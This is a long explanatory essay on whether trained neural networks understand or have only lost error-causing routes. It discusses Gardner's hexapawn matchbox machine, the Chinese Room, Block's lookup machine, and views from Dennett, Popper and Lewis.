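# Does a trained network understand, or has it only lost the connections that caused errors?

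## How training changes a network, and what "understanding" can mean

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Suppose engineers train a network to add whole numbers from 0 to 99. Its answers are random before training, but afterwards it answers 27 + 35 with 62 and gets nearly every other sum right. Some people would say it understands addition because it can add. Others would say that training has only stopped it from giving wrong answers, which can happen without any understanding. This elimination argument matters beyond arithmetic because developers make chatbots with the same kind of training. Judging it requires knowing what training does to a network and using the word "understand" carefully.

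### Units, weights and training

A network consists of many simple, connected units. Input units receive the problem, output units hold the result, and hidden units lie in between. In the adding network, the input units could encode the digits of the two numbers, and 199 output units could represent the possible answers from 0 to 198. The most active output unit gives the network's answer.

Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, an entry on neural networks as models of the mind, nearly every unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and often adjusts the total, for instance by returning zero unless the total reaches a threshold. If two units with activities 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 0.8 and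 −0.4, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The second unit lowers the total because its weight is negative. If that weight were zero, the second unit would have no effect on the third, as if they weren't connected. Two networks with the same layout can behave quite differently only because their weights differ.

Training sets the network's weights. Engineers start with random weights and give the network an example, such as 27 + 35, for which they already know the answer. Suppose the untrained network responds most strongly at the unit for 52. The training program measures how far the output values are from the desired ones, uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to shrink that error, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. Some go up, some go down, and many hardly move. The unit for 62 now responds a little more to this sum and the unit for 52 a little less. One step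 may not correct the answer to this sum, and it also affects the answers to others because they all depend on the same weights. The program repeats this process with more examples, usually for hundreds of thousands of steps or more, and nobody writes in a rule for carrying the one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100 independent experts, describes training in two ways. In the first, algorithms adjust the strength of connections when the model makes mistakes. In the second, the model discovers ways to represent its data. For example, the early layers of an image network might come to detect edges, and deeper layers might combine those edges into faces. Both describe the same process, but the elimination argument relies on the first description and its opponents rely on the second.

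Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, go through the loop with more than one kind of feedback. They first learn to predict the next token in a passage. A token is a word or a piece of one; a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the next token. If a web page has "27 + 35 = 62", a training step makes "62" slightly more probable after the equals sign. This stage runs for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples.

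Developers then train the model further, adjusting the same weights. Some of this training gives the model more examples to imitate, such as instructions paired with good responses. In another part, called reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and receives a score that serves as a reward or penalty. The score may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely and outputs like the penalised ones less likely. This feedback gives much less information than text prediction, which supplies the right token at every position. A reward can be a single number for a page of working, with no correct version to copy.

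Pruning is a separate operation from training, though loosely describing training as cutting away bad connections makes the two sound alike. To prune a network, engineers remove chosen connections by setting their weights to zero. They usually start with a network that already works, estimate how much each weight matters (the crudest estimate is its size), and zero the lowest-ranked ones. Then they decide whether to stop or prune further. The aim is a smaller network that takes less computation to run and is about as accurate as before. The name recalls the loss of connections between nerve cells in the developing brains of mammals. Pruning of this kind removes weights because the network can do without them, not because they caused errors.

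### Three senses of understanding

There is no agreed definition of understanding to apply to the adding network. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), Mitchell and Krakauer report a survey from that year in which 480 language-processing researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Each researcher had to decide what a non-trivial sense would be, so it is hard to know how much of the split came from different views about machines and how much from different definitions of understanding.

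A more recent survey, *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), describes two core accounts of understanding, one based on what a system can do and one based on what it has inside. It also describes two further requirements that people sometimes add, concerning the system's history and its experience. For the dispute about training, it is convenient to treat these additions together as parts of what people mean by grasping a meaning. The three senses of understanding are then ability, an internal model, and grasp of meaning.

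Understanding as ability means being able to answer questions about something, explain it and apply it correctly across a wide range of cases, including new ones. A pupil who understands addition in this sense can do sums she has never seen, say why she carried the one, and add up a shopping bill. Most testing of AI systems fits this sense. It also has philosophical roots in Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. On that view, someone understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a framework along these lines, which people can adapt to different subjects by changing the questions, answers and explanations.

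Someone can give a single right answer without having ability in this sense. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses the case of a child who knows that faulty wiring caused a fire because somebody told her, but can't explain how. Wei also stresses that understanding comes in degrees. A child who explains the Earth's orbit by the Sun's gravity may count as understanding it in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar. So the question about the adding network needs a standard, and explaining the carry is a higher one than producing the number.

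Understanding as an internal model means having internal states that mirror how the subject matter is organised and that produce the answers. In the adding network, these states might be laid out like a number line, so that raising either input by one always moves the state along by the same step. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the related idea that understanding something means grasping the connections that hold it together. AI researchers often call such internal models "world models". *Beyond World Models* (2025) collects remarks about them by Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. LeCun suggested in 2022 that world models may explain why humans and animals learn so much better than machines. Ng wrote in 2023 that language models build complex enough models of the world to understand it to some extent.

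The states are required to produce the answers because encoding a law may not be enough to understand it. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, however accurate the encoding.

To understand, in the sense of grasping meaning, is to have thoughts that are about something for the thinker itself. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which people understand because they have bodies, but which a language model can use without ever having felt a tickle. The best-known example is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese is locked in a room, receives messages in Chinese, and follows a book of instructions to find suitable replies. The person seems to those outside to understand Chinese, but Searle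 holds that the person does not.

People disagree about what is missing in such cases. It may be a history that connects the words to things in the world, as a person's concept of a strawberry traces back, directly or through other people, to strawberries. It may also be conscious experience. A system could have the history without the experience, and Chen and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that people have. It says that language models have rich internal representations but lack human-like understanding, which is consistent if the two senses of understanding are kept separate.

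### One sense without another

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance, which affects the measured distances. Two imaginary characters, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, agree on every fact about the programs but can still disagree about which one understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance at least partly constitutes understanding, so he or she can conclude that LOOK-UP does. Dr Decode treats the scores as indirect evidence about what lies inside, and prefers EQUATION because it captures how distance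 depends on time.

Others who hold the ability view can use a wider test than Dr Benchmark's, and that test can favour EQUATION without anyone looking inside it. For a time missing from the table, such as 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing. But no finite set of tests settles exactly which ability a system has. For example, EQUATION may deserve credit for falling objects in general, or only for objects falling in a vacuum.

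Arithmetic offers similar cases. A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 is always right within its range but contains no model of addition. A pocket calculator follows steps that mirror column addition and can handle much larger numbers, yet few people think "62" means anything to it. A child who can count out seven apples and eight apples has some grasp of what numbers are about, but may still say that 7 + 8 is 14. Keller and Eisenmann make the same point about AI, that a machine can understand on an ability-based account but not on a model-based one.

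Many arguments about machine understanding go wrong because people switch between these senses. One person points out that the network gets its sums right, another replies that numbers mean nothing to it, and the first produces more test results, which the second never disputed. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety. One cites its internal states, one its test scores, one its history and one its experience, and they will keep arguing about different things until they say which account of understanding they hold. One person can also make this mistake alone, by showing that a system lacks one kind of understanding and then concluding that it has none.

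Claims about understanding are also clearer when they specify the system and what it is supposed to understand. A language model and the calculator program it uses for sums form a system that adds reliably, though the model may not add reliably on its own. A network might also understand two-digit addition, in the ability sense, without understanding that addition is related to subtraction.

### Generalisation, shortcuts, circuits and interventions

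Generalisation, which is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data, matters to anyone who considers understanding an ability. Engineers could train the adding network on 7,000 of the 10,000 possible sums and test it on the other 3,000. Success would show that it had done more than store the training sums. A harder test would be to train it only on numbers below 50 and then ask for 73 + 88, because the test sums would differ systematically from the training sums. Researchers call success on this second kind of test out-of-distribution generalisation.

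A network can pass the easier test by using a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. Suppose the task is to judge whether a written sum is correct, and in the examples every correct sum happens to end in an even digit and every incorrect one in an odd digit. A network can score perfectly by checking only the last digit. Testing it on held-back examples will not expose the shortcut, because they follow the same pattern. The test needs new sums that break it. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call a system's correlations shortcuts if it had a huge stock of them that gave it abilities equivalent to human understanding.

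Researchers who care about internal models look for circuits, which are sets of units and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as working out whether a sum needs a carry. A single unit can respond to several concepts, so they often trace circuits through features. A feature is a pattern of activity across many units that corresponds to one recognisable concept.

A network may have activity that accompanies carrying without using it, so researchers test its role through intervention. They change an internal state and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. If they suppress the supposed carry signal while the network works on 27 + 35, the answer should fall from 62 to 52. If it stays at 62, the network may not have been using the signal, or another part of the network may be able to do the same job.

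## The argument that a machine can lose its errors without understanding anything

The elimination argument is easiest to assess for a machine simple enough to inspect completely. Martin Gardner described one in his mathematical games column in *Scientific American* in March 1962. It consists of 24 matchboxes and some coloured beads, and it learns to play a small board game perfectly just by losing beads. Hardly anyone would say that the boxes understand the game, and the argument holds that a trained network may not understand its task either.

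### A machine made of matchboxes

The game, hexapawn, uses a three-by-three board. Each player starts with three chess pawns on the row nearest them. As in chess, a pawn moves straight ahead onto an empty square, here always one square at a time, or captures an enemy pawn one square diagonally ahead. A player wins by getting a pawn to the far row, capturing all the enemy pawns, or leaving the opponent without a legal move. The human moves first and the machine second.

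*How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play* (Gardner, 1962) describes a machine with one box for each position it can face: two for its first move, 11 for its second and 11 for its third. Each box has a drawing of the position on it, with an arrow in a different colour for every legal move. Inside is one bead to match each arrow. To make the machine's move, the operator finds the box that matches the board, shakes it, takes out a bead without looking and makes the move shown by the arrow of that colour. At first the moves are random, and Gardner calls the untrained machine an idiot. If the machine wins, the operator puts all the beads back. If it loses, the operator removes the bead for its last move and puts the others back.

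Suppose the human opens by advancing the left pawn (left and right are from the human's side). This blocks the machine's left pawn. The machine has three legal moves, so the box for this position holds three beads: red for capturing the advanced pawn with the centre pawn, green for moving the centre pawn forward, and blue for moving the right pawn forward. The operator draws green. The human replies by advancing the right pawn. Each of the machine's pawns now has a human pawn directly in front of it and nothing to capture, so the machine can't move and loses. The operator throws away the green bead, leaving red and blue.

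The chance of the red move has gone from one in three to one in two, although nobody has touched the red bead. In a later game with the same opening, the operator draws blue. The human's left pawn captures the machine's centre pawn and reaches the far row, so the operator removes the blue bead too. Only the red bead is left, and the machine now always answers this opening with the capture. This is the right reply, because however the human continues, the machine has a move that wins at once. If the operator had drawn red in the first game and won, all three beads would have gone back in the box, and the machine would have been just as likely to blunder the next time.

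An empty box shows that the machine's previous move was a mistake. Every move from that position has already lost, so the machine resigns and the operator removes the bead for the previous move. The operator therefore never removes the bead for a sound move, only for one that allowed an immediate defeat or led to a position with no safe move.

In the 50-game run that Gardner charts, the machine had learned to play perfectly after 36 games. It had lost 11 of them and won 25. It learned only by losing a bead after each loss, and the wins changed nothing. The machine learns fastest against a strong player, because a bad move is removed only after it leads to a loss.

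Every good move was in the boxes from the start. Gardner didn't have to know which moves were good, because he included all the legal ones. But the machine can't make a move that he left out or respond to a position that has no box, so it couldn't play on a board with four columns. It also has no box for an opening with the right-hand pawn, because Gardner drew only the left-hand version. The operator has to notice that one position is the mirror image of the other and reverse the drawing, so this small insight into the game comes from a person.

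Gardner took the idea from the biologist Donald Michie, whose matchbox machine MENACE played noughts and crosses and learned from wins and draws as well as losses. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, by Michie, reports that it had 287 boxes. After a loss, the operator removed one bead from every box used in the game. After a draw, the operator added one bead of the colour played to each of those boxes, and after a win added three, so good moves could become more likely. A sound opening move could lose a bead because of a later blunder, so Michie put more beads in the early boxes to make a single result change the odds less. He gave up his first tournament against MENACE after losing eight games out of ten.

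Gardner points out that his machine could also add beads after wins. It would then take longer to eliminate bad moves but would play them less often in the meantime. As he built it, the machine uses negative-only learning, in which a system changes after a wrong output and stays the same after a right one. The physicists Dante Chialvo and Per Bak later designed a neural network on the same principle.

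### The argument in premises

People usually state only part of the elimination argument, for example by remarking that training merely knocks the mistakes out of a chatbot. The version below is a reconstruction, and neither Gardner nor Michie made it. A similar published view is the "deflationary" one, which Beckmann and Queloz describe in order to argue against it. On that view, a language model continues "The best pet is a" with "dog" or "cat" by relying on how often each followed those words in its training text, or at best on a large collection of similarly shallow rules of thumb. While the deflationary view is about what a network contains after training, the elimination argument is about how the contents got there, so it could apply even to a network whose contents looked sophisticated.

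For a trained network, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before training, the network understood nothing.
2. The routes to the right answers were already in it, by chance or by design.
3. Training only removed other routes, the ones that led to errors.
4. Removing a wrong route adds no grasp of why it was wrong.
5. Giving right answers is not, by itself, understanding.

So the trained network behaves as if it understood, while nothing in it understands.

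All five premises are plausible for the hexapawn machine. The green bead was removed because the machine lost. It would also have been removed if the human had won under a different rule, and the box would look the same afterwards, so it holds no record that the pawns were stuck.

Almost everyone accepts that a network with random weights understands nothing, but each of the other premises has opponents. Anyone who looks at how training works may deny that the right routes were there beforehand, or that training only removed the wrong ones. Training the adding network raised some weights and lowered others, which looks more like MENACE than like Gardner's machine. Others will reject the premise that removing a wrong route adds no understanding, because they think repeated correction is how anything comes to understand, or that it gives a network's internal states their meaning. They can also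 accept that no single removal adds understanding but argue that thousands of removals together do.

Defenders of the ability view will dispute the claim that right answers aren't enough for understanding. They think right answers are enough if they cover a wide enough range and include explanations. They can still agree that the matchboxes don't understand hexapawn, because the boxes can't explain a move or cope with a new position. Defenders of the elimination argument will insist that no range of answers would be enough.

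If the premises about training turn out to be false of some network, this argument can't show that the network lacks understanding, but the network might still lack it.

### Real and "as if" understanding

Two well-known thought experiments support the claim that right answers aren't enough for understanding. One is John Searle's Chinese Room, and the trained matchboxes can illustrate it. Someone who had never heard of hexapawn could operate them by matching the board to a drawing, shaking the box and moving a piece as the arrow shows, and would win every game without knowing it was a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists Alan Turing's 1948 "paper machine" for chess as a forerunner of Searle's argument. The machine was a set of written instructions that a person could carry out without knowing how to play.

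*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about programs, written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't say so, and Schank's programs could answer such questions too. In the Chinese Room, Searle imagines doing such a program's work by hand, matching Chinese symbols purely by their shapes. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. People outside the room find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English. He has everything the program could give a computer and still doesn't understand Chinese, so he concludes that running the program can't be enough to make a computer understand it.

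People say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle regards this as a metaphor, which comes naturally because tools are extensions of our own purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* uses "as-if" for the seeming understanding that simulated thought produces, in contrast to real understanding. It also sets out a later version of the argument with three premises: programs are formal (they work on symbols by shape alone), minds have contents (thoughts are about things), and form alone is not enough for content.

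The systems reply, which Searle thought perhaps the most common, is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the system as a whole may understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise all of it and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Some of his critics, including David Cole and Ned Block, think this would produce something like two people in one head, and that the English speaker's not understanding Chinese wouldn't show that the other didn't understand it either. A related reply, the virtual mind reply, is that running the program might create a new mind that is neither the man nor the room, much as one games console can run both a clever character and a stupid one.

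The robot reply is that the program understands nothing while it stays in the room, but could understand if it were put in a robot with cameras and limbs, which would give its symbols causal links to things like hamburgers. Searle answers that some of the symbols he receives might come from a camera, and some he sends out might move the robot's arms, without his knowing it. He would still only be matching symbols by their shapes. Many philosophers of language would reply that such links can help give words their meaning even if the man in the room is unaware of them. They need not follow Searle in tying meaning to consciousness.

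The other minds reply is that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so it seems unfair to ask more of a computer. Searle answers that his question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thinks it can't just be computation and its output, since those can occur without any understanding.

Two further replies come closer to neural networks. In the first, a program simulates the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines replacing the nerve cells with water pipes and valves, which he operates according to instructions, and says the plumbing would understand no more than the room does. The second reply came in 1990 from Paul and Patricia Churchland, who argued that a brain-like machine consists of many simple units working at once, so nobody should expect one unit to understand what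 they are all doing. Searle answers with a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a few instructions, and says that neither the individuals nor the group would understand Chinese. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had published a similar scene in 1961, in which 1,400 students in a stadium pass numbers to one another and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence. Jack Copeland's objection to the gymnasium argument is that something can be true of a group even if it is false of every member.

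Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* makes a different criticism of the Chinese Room by explaining why it is so persuasive. Readers picture a rulebook that somebody wrote in advance, full of symbols with no systematic relation to one another, so that "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to anything else. That was a reasonable picture of AI in 1980, but nobody wrote the rules in a trained network, and related words have related internal states. Kim doesn't conclude that networks understand, and points out that a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. But if the picture no longer fits, the intuition based on it needs other support before anyone applies it to a network.

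I find it helpful to ask what the elimination argument would gain even if Searle were right.

Searle's argument would add only the premise that right answers aren't enough for understanding. It covers every program, so it would apply equally to one that engineers had built up rule by rule without ever removing an error. Someone who accepts it therefore doesn't need the account of training. Block's machine offers another reason to accept the premise for those who reject Searle's argument.

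### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses an example to try to refute the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody says. By intelligence Block means having thought or reason, but people often use the example in arguments about understanding too.

Block describes a machine that replies sensibly to everything a judge types for an hour, yet he says it has the intelligence of a toaster. Because English has a finite number of words, the number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers picks out all those in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random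 and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters came up with the brilliant moves he plays. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

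*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a more ordinary case. A driver called Maha has to collect her children from school on the way home, from a starting point she has never used before. If she arrives home with them, she may have followed a map, tried every road until she found the school, or followed a rule such as taking every right turn. Her arrival doesn't show which. A failure wouldn't show that she had no map, because roadworks might have blocked the way.

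*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processing, matters for judging it unintelligent. Others might keep the behavioural definition but add that an intelligent system must avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it has accepted his main point.

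His example still gives the elimination argument only limited support. It shows that one kind of processing isn't intelligent, and Block allows that many other kinds could be. He even expects that people would make an intelligent machine by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he says its intelligence would then be its own. The hexapawn machine is much like his lookup machine, since it finds each move by matching a position to a box. Further evidence is needed to show that a trained network also works this way.

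### The argument from size

Some of that evidence is simple arithmetic. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of exactly 20 words. Even if a network had ten trillion (10¹³) weights and each could hold a complete reply, it would have replies for only about one prompt in 10⁸¹.

Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and a critic may say that a table needn't cover them. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he supposes, arbitrarily as he says, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. That is only about 100 times the number of weights in the example, so for single sentences the argument is much weaker than 10⁹⁴ suggests. It becomes strong again when the conversation continues, because two such sentences in a row give 10³⁰ possibilities, and the hundred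 or so that fit into an hour give 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

These numbers don't weaken Block's argument, because he is attacking a definition, and a merely possible counterexample is enough for that. They do matter to the claim that an actual network is a lookup machine. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, treat this claim as a null hypothesis, a default explanation for researchers to try to refute. They reject it, but they take it seriously because networks can memorise a great deal. Networks have learned random labels for millions of examples, where there was no principle to discover. A model's training text may also contain the questions on a test, and then its right answers are weak evidence of understanding.

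The arithmetic shows that a network can't store all its answers one by one, though it may store some. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used the same limit to argue against language models, writing that a model would need to memorise infinitely many stimulus-response pairs to answer coherently as its inputs changed. Models now coherently answer many prompts that nobody had written before, so they must be doing something other than retrieving whole replies.

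A program can handle new inputs without understanding them. A pocket calculator, for example, can add numbers without having each sum stored. *Representation in large language models* describes an imaginary translation program that sorts English words by the pairs of letters in them. Given "kitty", a word it hasn't processed before, the program translates it as *chaton*, the French for kitten, because "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten". It does this without knowing anything about cats. *Representation in large language models* argues that even this program is more than a lookup table, because its groups of letter pairs serve as simple representations of its input, though these represent only spelling and are far from a model of kittens.

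The elimination argument can still hold, because it doesn't require a separate stored answer for every prompt. Its defenders can say that the routes left after training are general, each giving right answers to many prompts. But this makes it harder to believe that the right routes were there from the start. Gardner could represent every legal move with sweets in 24 boxes. Nobody could do the same for 10⁹⁴ prompts, so defenders have to explain how general routes to the right answers existed in a network of random weights before training began.

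## The reply that removing errors can be how understanding arises

Someone could accept the elimination argument's account of training and still reject its conclusion. Even if a network came to answer correctly only because training removed its routes to wrong answers, that is a fact about the network's past, and the conclusion is about what the network is like now. Critics often make this point with natural selection, which also works by removing failures and produced brains that understand.

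### Natural selection

An animal that fails to notice predators tends to die before it has offspring, so it doesn't pass on whatever made it inattentive. Over hundreds of millions of years, deaths like this helped shape eyes and brains. No single death taught the animal anything, and natural selection doesn't understand predators. Yet some of the resulting brains do, and a few understand arithmetic. So a system may end up understanding even if no single removal adds any understanding.

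Keller and Eisenmann use evolution to argue against a related claim, that predicting the next token is too simple a task to produce anything as complex as cognition. Evolution's objectives, as they put it, are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, but these objectives led animals to pursue other things that help with both, such as protecting a territory and forming social bonds. Similarly, a network might get better at predicting what follows "27 + 35 =" by learning to add, although its training scored only its predictions.

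The comparison with evolution shows only that such a process can lead to understanding, not that training has done so. Natural selection also produced mushrooms and livers, which don't understand anything. Evolution also adds new variants through mutation and the mixing of parents' genes, and the human brain was not already present in the first cells. If training only removed connections, it would be a poor match for evolution, so anyone who relies on the comparison also has to show that training builds something.

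How a system came about can also matter as evidence. If a pupil gets full marks on an addition test and her teacher then learns that she had seen the answer sheet, the teacher loses his reason for thinking that she can add, though she may still be able to. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call arguments of this kind about language models the etiological strategy. A critic explains a model's behaviour by its causal history, without mentioning a mind, and so weakens the case that it has one. Grzankowski and colleagues take the strategy seriously but find that it isn't decisive, partly because such arguments tend to assume what they are meant to prove. They think people may provisionally attribute knowledge and beliefs to language models, but should be more careful about attributing consciousness.

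The hexapawn machine's training history does weaken the evidence that it understands the game, because we know that losing beads can lead to perfect play without any understanding. To make the same case against a network that answers questions and gives explanations on many subjects, a critic would have to show that removing errors could produce all of that without also producing understanding. The two sides disagree about whether it could.

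### Dennett on competence and comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that don't depend on understanding. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's similar-looking church in Barcelona. Gaudí had drawings and reasons for his design, while termites build the mound without a plan or a leader. Similarly, Dennett says, computers can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

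The phrase seems to support the elimination argument only when read on its own. Dennett also points out that Gaudí's brain was made of nerve cells that understood no more about churches than termites do. He concludes that comprehension is built out of competences that lack comprehension, and that it comes in degrees. On this view, comprehension depends on which competences a system has and how they work together, and looking for an extra ingredient that turns competence into comprehension is a mistake.

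In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett suggests how removing errors and understanding might work together by asking where creatures make their mistakes. The simplest have fixed behaviour, and the badly designed ones die. Others try things out and repeat what works, so a mistake wastes an attempt but usually doesn't kill them. Dennett calls a third kind Popperian, after the philosopher Karl Popper. These creatures try out an action in their heads and drop it if it seems likely to go badly. To do this, they need an inner model of the world good enough to reveal the mistake in advance. The hexapawn machine never does this, since the operator removes a bead only after it has lost a real game.

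Dennett's account doesn't specify how much competence, or what arrangement of it, is enough for comprehension. He didn't think the AI systems of 2017 had reached that point. He worried that people would overestimate how much their new tools understood and give them authority too soon. So his view answers one objection to machine understanding but doesn't establish that any particular network understands.

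### Popper and Lewis on ruling things out

Some theories of knowledge treat eliminating errors as central. Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose a bold answer to a problem, test it as hard as they can and discard it if it fails. He summarised this as P₁ → TT → EE → P₂, where a problem leads to a tentative theory, then to the elimination of errors, and then to a new problem. A theory that survives has not been proved true, because the next test might refute it. Popper thought that knowledge grows this way from the amoeba to Einstein, but that Einstein, unlike the amoeba, looks for his own errors and can put a theory into words, so that he can reject it without being harmed by its failure.

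The hexapawn machine is at the amoeba's end of this scale, since somebody else has to find its errors. The adding network is there too, because a separate training program compares its answers with the right ones. A language model that writes out its working may be a little further along, because it can drop a faulty step before it answers.

Popper helps critics of the elimination argument less than this suggests. In his account, elimination needs conjectures but doesn't produce them. He also thought that knowledge could exist without anyone knowing it. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he imagines books of logarithms that a computer has calculated and printed and that nobody ever reads, and he says they still contain knowledge. If a trained network contains knowledge only in the way those books do, defenders of the elimination argument can agree with Popper and still say that the network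 understands nothing.

David Lewis's "Elusive Knowledge" (1996) seems closer to what they deny, because it is about what a knower has. According to Lewis, someone knows that something is so if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it isn't so, except those we are properly ignoring. Evidence here means the person's perceptual experience and memory, which eliminate a possibility if they would have been different had that possibility been actual.

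Suppose Maya reads on a station's departure board that her train leaves from platform 4. Her evidence eliminates the ordinary case where the train leaves from platform 2, because the board would then show platform 2. It doesn't eliminate the possibility that the board is faulty and wrongly shows platform 4, because she would then see the same thing. In everyday conversation we can ignore this possibility and say that she knows which platform her train leaves from. We can't properly ignore it if the board really is faulty, or once somebody has raised the possibility.

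Training can eliminate a network's wrong answers until only the right one is left, as Maya's evidence leaves only platform 4, but this doesn't show that the network knows in the same way. Maya's own evidence rules out the other platforms, whereas a procedure outside the network removes its wrong answers, as the operator does for the matchboxes. Her evidence also rules out ways the world might be, rather than ways of responding to it, which are what the operator removes.

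A better comparison is between Maya and the trained network as it answers. If the adding network's internal states in response to 27 + 35 exclude 52 and 72, then the input is ruling out answers, much as the board does for Maya. Training would correspond to the evolution that gave her eyes and the schooling that taught her to read, which she didn't direct either. This answers the objection that an outside procedure did the removing. It doesn't show that the network has evidence in Lewis's sense, because the network may have no perceptual experience or memory.

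Lewis's account is otherwise undemanding. He doesn't require justification for knowledge, and he allows that a timid student may know an answer without believing it. But knowing something isn't the same as understanding it. The child who was told that faulty wiring caused a fire may meet his conditions for knowing this and still be unable to explain how it happened.

### The redescription fallacy

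Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system can't have some capacity because its operations can be described in simpler terms. For example, people often dismiss a language model's abilities by saying that it "just" predicts tokens or multiplies numbers. Millière and Buckner accept such descriptions but don't think they rule out other capacities. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers hitting strings, and nobody concludes that brains can't think because their activity consists of nerve cells firing.

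The claim that training just removes errors uses the word "just" in a similar way. Millière and Buckner are discussing descriptions of what a system does, whereas the elimination argument is about how the system came to do it. In both cases, though, a true statement about small steps is supposed to settle what the whole system can do.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* also accepts that current language models predict the next token, but explains why this tells us little about the systems people build with them. Developers can connect a model to tools, so that some of the text it predicts is a command. If the model writes a command for a calculator, the result comes back as text that the model uses for its next predictions. The model is a "next-token predictor" with or without the calculator, although what it can do differs.

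An argument from a low-level description can succeed if it comes with evidence that no system of that kind could have the capacity. For example, we can fairly call the matchboxes only beads in boxes, because we can inspect all 24 and see that nothing in them could explain a move or deal with a wider board. Searle's followers would say that the Chinese Room provides the same kind of evidence about every program, so they don't commit the fallacy if his argument works.

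Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that a network understands anything, either. Hammers hit a piano's strings whether a musician is playing or a cat is walking over the keys. Millière and Buckner think that knowing a network's design, size, training task and training data is often not enough to settle such questions, and that researchers also have to study what the trained network does and what happens inside it.

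### Judging a system only by its success

Another response is to stop asking about understanding. In *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, the physicists Wakeling and Bak (2001) propose to judge intelligence by asking a practical question, "how good is this system at doing what it's meant to do?" Their first example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which moves towards glucose if it senses any nearby, and otherwise turns over and moves some distance in a random direction before trying again. They call this an intelligent response to the problem of finding food. They also say that a "zombie", a creature that looks and acts just like a human being but has no conscious awareness, would be just as intelligent as a human.

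Wakeling and Bak's view comes partly from experiments with small neural networks that use negative-only learning. In each round of a game, 251 networks choose one of two groups, and those in the smaller group win. Each network remembers which group won in the last few rounds. After a loss, the connections it used become weaker. When the networks' memories ranged from one round to eight, none of them won half the time, so they would have done better by choosing at random. But when they put one network with a memory of three rounds among 250 with a memory of two, it chose correctly about 99.8% of the time.

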